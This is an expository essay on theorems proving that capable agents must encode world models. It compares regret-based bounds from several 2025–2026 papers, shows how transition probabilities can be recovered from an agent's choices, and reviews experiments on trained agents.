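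The model has to be causal because the agent must cope with interventions. If the machine tends to be hot on days when it fails, the heat may be a cause of the failures or a result of them. An agent that still predicts well after somebody cools the machine must encode which it is.

The theorem covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, such as predictions and classifications. It does not apply to a thermostat, which changes the temperature it measures.

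### Reading probabilities off an agent's choices

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for agents that act over many steps. One example is a maintenance robot that must either repair a faulty machine or find an engineer. The repair takes several steps, any of which may go wrong, so the robot's best choice depends on how likely the steps are to succeed. If the robot usually chooses well, its choices carry information about those probabilities.

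In this setting, the environment has finitely many states, the agent can see which state it is in, and it can get from any state to any other. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability p. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as going to the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal up to a certain length, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

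An observer can estimate p by offering the agent a choice between two goals. Both require it to try action a in state s a total of n times. To achieve one goal, the outcome s′ must occur at most k times, and to achieve the other, more than k times. The agent's first action commits it to one of them. The proof then works as follows:

1. The number of times X that s′ occurs in n attempts has a binomial distribution with mean np. The best possible chances of achieving the two goals are P(X ≤ k) and P(X > k).
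2. When k is small, "more than k" is more likely, and when k is large, "at most k" is. As the observer raises k from 0 to n, a perfect agent switches at the median of X, which is within 1 of np.
3. An imperfect agent may switch early or late, but it may choose the less likely goal only if that goal's chance is at least 1 − δ times the other's. This keeps its switching point k* close to np, so k*/n is an estimate of p.

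The error of this estimate is at most

√(p(1 − p) / (n(1 − δ)))

Here n is the goal depth, the number of attempts the agent must reason about. Richens and colleagues count sub-goals, so their depth is 2n + 1. For p = 0.3 and δ = 0.05, the error is at most 0.047 with 100 attempts and 0.0047 with 10,000. If δ is 0.9, meaning the agent's chance of success may be only a tenth of the best possible, the bounds rise to 0.145 and 0.0145. For any δ below 1, the error approaches zero as n increases.

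The assumption behind this very strong conclusion is more demanding than it looks, because it gets stronger with depth. Suppose an agent bets as if p were 0.35 when it is really 0.3. With 100 attempts, its worst choice is to bet on more than 34 occurrences, which has a 16 per cent chance of success, while the alternative has an 84 per cent chance. With 10,000 attempts, it would bet on more than 3,499 occurrences when the expected number is 3,000, and it would almost certainly fail, so no single δ below 1 holds for this agent at every depth.

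*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that this problem affects every non-optimal agent whose choices depend only on the current state and the goal. For every δ below 1, there is some goal, at some depth, on which such an agent violates the bound.

### Bets with average regret

Nayebi requires agents to be competent on average across goals rather than on every goal, and also allows agents that choose at random. As before, an agent that starts with action L bets that the outcome will occur at most k times in n attempts, and one that starts with R bets that it will occur more than k times.

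A lemma turns regret into a limit on wrong bets. Suppose that the better bet succeeds with probability ½ + m and the worse one with probability ½ − m, where m is the margin. An agent that picks the worse bet with probability w loses 2mw of its chance of success. As a fraction of the best chance, this is a normalized regret of

δ = w · 4m / (1 + 2m)

If the margin is at least γ, it follows that

w ≤ δ / c(γ),  c(γ) = 4γ / (1 + 2γ)

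For γ = 0.25, the better bet succeeds at least 75 per cent of the time and c(γ) is 2/3. A regret of 0.05 on such a bet means the agent picks the wrong side at most 7.5 per cent of the time. When the margin is close to zero, both bets are about equally good, so a wrong choice adds almost no regret, and low regret does not limit how often the agent chooses wrongly.

To estimate p, an observer adds up the probabilities with which the agent bets on "more than k", for k from 0 to n, subtracts one half and divides by n. For a perfect agent, the sum is the median of X. Nayebi's Theorem 1 bounds the damage that wrong bets can do to this estimate by splitting them into two groups:

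- Bets with a margin below γ. These occur only when k is within t standard deviations of np, where t = √((1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ)). There are at most about t√n of them, so they add at most about t/√n to the error even if the agent gets them all wrong.
- Bets with a margin of at least γ. By the lemma, these add at most about δ̄/c(γ), where δ̄ is the average regret over all bets.

Averaged over all combinations of state, action and outcome, the error is therefore at most

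t/√n + δ̄/c(γ)

plus terms of order 1/n. The table gives the value of this expression for γ = 0.25.

| Attempts n | Average regret 0.01 | Average regret 0.05 | Average regret 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| 10,000 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| No limit | 0.015 | 0.075 | 0.15 |

In the proof, the terms of order 1/n total about 3.5/n, which adds about 0.035 for n = 100 and 0.00035 for n = 10,000.

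With an average regret of 0.05, increasing the depth never brings the bound below 0.075. This floor depends on γ, which is chosen in the proof and is not a property of the agent. As γ approaches ½, the floor falls towards 0.05, but t grows without limit, so getting near the floor takes many more attempts. The best choice of γ improves the bounds only slightly, to about 0.24 for 100 attempts and 0.084 for 10,000.

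A better proof could not remove the floor entirely. The agent that mistakes a p of 0.3 for 0.35 bets wrongly on about 5 per cent of the values of k. Its average regret is about 0.027 for n = 100 and 0.047 for n = 10,000, and it never exceeds 0.05. It makes exactly the bets a perfect agent would make if p were 0.35, so an observer who sees only the bets will always misestimate p by about 0.05. A limit on average regret allows this agent to fail completely on a few bets, but the requirement of Richens and colleagues does not.

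The floor is proportional to the regret, much as the permitted leak rate of a thermostat's memory was proportional to the tolerance. But in a large environment, an agent may achieve a regret that looks small without knowing anything about it. With 20 states, the probabilities of the possible next states add up to 1, so they average 0.05. If a next state has probability p, an agent that always bets on "at most k" is wrong only when k is below about np, which happens in a fraction p of the bets, so its regret averaged over all outcomes is about 0.05 or less. The theorem is therefore informative only when the average regret is well below one divided by the number of states, or when the environment has very few states.

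### When the agent cannot see everything

Nayebi also covers agents that see only part of the environment's state. Each test specifies a sequence of actions and an observable event, such as a certain reading at the end, and the agent bets on whether the event will occur. The lemma applies as before, so an agent with low average regret must usually bet on the likelier outcome when the odds clearly favor one. Nayebi also requires that the odds clearly favor each outcome reasonably often, which excludes evaluations an agent could pass by always giving the same answer.

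One consequence is that an agent may need memory to distinguish situations in which its sensor gives the same reading. Suppose a thermometer reads 20 °C on a mild night, when the room loses 500 watts, and also on a cold night, when it loses 1,500. The agent has to bet on whether the room will fall below 18 °C if the heater stays off for an hour. It will fall to 19 °C on the mild night and 17 °C on the cold one. An agent with the same memory on both nights will make the same bet and be wrong once.

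Under Nayebi's Theorem 5, the average regret is at least f/3 if such confusions affect a fraction f of the tests and the correct bets have margins of at least 0.25. An agent with an average regret of 0.05 can therefore have such confusions in at most 15 per cent of the tests. The theorem applies only to situations that look the same at the moment of decision. In a room with a plain thermostat, the reading would differ between the two nights, so the agent could bet correctly without any memory.

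Good bets do not reveal exact probabilities. If an event has a 60 per cent chance, the best bet is that it will happen, and the same is true at 90 per cent. Nayebi proves that even a perfect agent's bets may therefore fail to determine the probabilities. An observer can recover them by asking the agent to choose between the event and a lottery with a known chance of winning, and then varying that chance. With K evenly spaced lotteries, the mean squared error of the recovered probabilities is at most

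2δ̄ + 1/(4K²)

An average regret of 0.05 with ten lotteries allows a root-mean-square error of 0.32, which is large for a probability. To guarantee an error of at most 0.05, the regret would have to be below about 0.00125. A moderate error adds little regret, as with the trader who bought weather tickets.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) instead keeps the goals of Richens and colleagues, which refer to the environment's true states, and shows that their method still works for an agent that cannot see those states. The result also covers agents whose choices are partly random, provided δ is below one half. This limit is needed because an agent that tosses a coin always has at least half the best possible chance of success on these bets, yet its choices reveal nothing about the environment.

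Cifuentes finds the result counterintuitive because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. It holds because the agent needs knowledge only for its first action, which decides the bet. After that the agent can move at random, since a random walk in these environments keeps returning to every state, and it may achieve its goal without ever knowing that it has. If the goals referred to observations rather than states, an agent that saw the same thing everywhere could be optimal without knowing any of the probabilities.

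### One-step goals and high gain

When a goal must be achieved in the next step, the agent doesn't need an accurate model. If one action reaches the goal with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.8, the best choice is the same as it would be if the probabilities were 0.2 and 0.1. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent's choices give no bound on any single probability, even if the agent is optimal for every one-step goal. Their proof uses an environment in which all actions have the same effects, so every choice is optimal whatever the probabilities are. Nayebi's bound is also uninformative for n = 1, where the only informative bet depends on whether the outcome's probability is above or below one half.

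Like an agent with one-step goals, a controller with high-gain feedback doesn't need a model, because frequent, prompt feedback replaces prediction. A simple thermostat must encode that heating warms the room, but not how much heat the room loses, because the next reading shows whether it has heated enough. An agent with one-step goals must encode which action is best, and it also receives the result immediately.

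Delay makes feedback less useful to both a thermostat and the agent in Nayebi's bets. A thermostat with a slow sensor cannot use high gain, so it needs a memory to keep the error small. The agent chooses a side before the first attempt and finds out whether it was right only after the last, when it can no longer switch.

The number of steps in a task matters less than whether the agent must commit to a choice early. An agent that wanders at random will eventually reach any list of states in any order, however long the list. Because it can keep trying, as a thermostat does, it has zero regret on such goals at every depth without having any model. A long task requires knowledge of probabilities when the agent must make an irreversible choice or has limited time. Cifuentes notes that adding a penalty for slowness might make his theorem false, because random wandering would no longer be optimal.

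The comparison with high gain is only an analogy. A designer can reduce a thermostat's error by raising the gain, but an agent has no equivalent setting. Delay harms a thermostat by making the loop unstable, but it harms an agent by leaving it without information. The models also differ, since an oscillator inside a controller generates a disturbance, while a table of transition probabilities predicts the results of actions, including ones the agent never takes.

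An agent with one-step goals may need far more knowledge than a thermostat. In an environment with 20 states, a one-step goal can be to reach any of about a million sets of states, and the agent must know the best action for each set from each starting state.

### Goals that nobody tests

The theorems apply only to the goals on which the agent does well. Nayebi acknowledges this limitation and argues that no theorem can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test. However, Richens and colleagues need only about n goals for each transition probability, or roughly 200,000 in total for an environment with 20 states and 5 actions when n is 100.

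A more serious difficulty is that the goals are artificial. Nobody would normally ask a robot to make a certain outcome occur at most 30 times in 100 attempts, and a robot good at ordinary work might fail at this. Cifuentes reduces the problem by using simpler goals that offer only two alternatives, such as one success or several failures in a row. If the probability of success is 0.3, a perfect agent prefers three failures in a row (probability 0.343) to one success, but prefers one success to four failures in a row (0.240). From these two choices alone, we can infer that the probability of success is between 0.276 and 0.318. As the goal depth n increases, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, apart from a logarithmic factor.

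An agent's policy for a single goal contains much less information about its environment. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculate that the optimal policy for one reward function contains n log m bits of this information, where n is now the number of states and m the number of actions. For 20 states and 5 actions, this is about 46 bits. A full model would have to specify 100 probability distributions, one for each state-action pair, so 46 bits could describe it only very roughly. The calculation assumes that the agent is optimal.

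Most agents will be good at some goals and bad at others, so several researchers now look for partial models. Lu and colleagues point out that success on a website may depend on one critical step, such as logging in, while mistakes about the rest of the site do no harm. They therefore test one transition at a time. Their bets compare exactly r occurrences with exactly r + 1, which locates the switching point more sharply. For an agent with failure rate δ on these bets, the error is at most

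1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δp(1 − p) / (1 − 2δ)

For p = 0.3, n = 100 and δ = 0.05, this is 0.017, compared with 0.047 for the method of Richens and colleagues. But the certification procedure compares the agent's choices with the true probability, so whoever runs it must already know that probability.

Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*. They show that an agent that can reliably achieve a set of intended results, such as picking up an uncovered block, must have a predictive model of the situations in which those results are possible. In tests on tabletop robot tasks, they used a language model both to select the feasible actions and to predict their effects. With this partial model, the planner searched fewer options and earned higher rewards than with a full model. The tests show that partial models are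 useful for planning, but only the proof supports the claim that agents must have them.

### Measurements on trained agents

Real agents may also fail the regret condition, and Richens and colleagues tested what happens then. They built random environments with 20 states and 5 actions and trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random exploration. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing. A simplified form of the observer's method still recovered the probabilities fairly well. With goals of depth 10, by the paper's count, the average error was 0.171 after 500 steps of training and 0.066 after 10,000. With goals of depth 100, it was 0.156 and 0.032.

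Increasing the depth from 100 to 600 reduced the error of the best-trained agents only from 0.032 to 0.031, probably because the agents' own knowledge limited the accuracy. Ten thousand steps provide about 100 observations for each combination of state and action, and a probability of 0.2 estimated from 100 observations is typically off by about 0.03.

This experiment supports the method more than it supports the theorem. The agents had a model by design, because they estimated transition probabilities from their data and planned with them. The observer recovered that model from their choices alone, but the result does not show that an agent trained without an explicit model would acquire one.

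Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, provide that evidence for agents that learn values. Such an agent estimates how much future reward each action will bring, but it is not trained to predict the next state. In a maze with one goal, two squares at the same distance from the goal have the same value, so it is not always possible to tell from the values which square an action leads to. Adding goals narrows the range of environments that fit the values. Letcher and colleagues search for the transition probabilities that best fit all of an agent's values.

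In a small maze with predictable movement, one goal was enough to recover the probabilities almost perfectly. A version with wind needed 4 goals, and one with random teleporting needed 20. Another agent was trained to move a simulated robot arm to four target positions. The model extracted from its values was accurate enough to train a new controller for reaching particular speeds, a kind of goal the original agent had never had. That controller was close to optimal in the real simulation.

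Across agents, performance and the accuracy of the extracted model had a rank correlation of 0.98. This fits the idea that better performance requires a better model, although longer training could also improve both. This result does not directly test Nayebi's bound, because the method uses the agent's numerical values as well as its choices, and values contain more information than choices do.

### Encoded or used

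An agent may encode a model without using it. Richens and colleagues accept this. Their theorem proves that the agent's policy contains the information, but does not prove that the agent plans with it. For example, an agent could in principle store a separate answer for every bet. An observer could calculate p from those answers, even though the agent had no single representation of p and could not apply it to a new kind of task.

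Still, the result is stronger than an observer's interpretation. Virgo and colleagues' theorem lets an observer attribute a model to a regulator, but they note that a simpler model might describe the regulator better. The methods of Richens and colleagues and of Nayebi instead recover the environment's actual probabilities, within a known error. An agent that had learned nothing about those probabilities could not provide them, except by luck or when the regret condition is too loose.

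To find out whether an agent uses its model, an experimenter has to change something inside it. Suppose a maintenance robot calls an engineer because it gives the repair a 30 per cent chance of success. If the experimenter raises this stored estimate to 90 per cent, a robot that uses it should attempt the repair and change its behaviour in other tasks that depend on the same repair. Richens and colleagues warn against using such experiments to prove that a model exists, because expecting consistent changes in behaviour already comes close to assuming a causal model. The experiment can still distinguish a robot that consults one stored estimate from one that has memorized a separate answer for each task.
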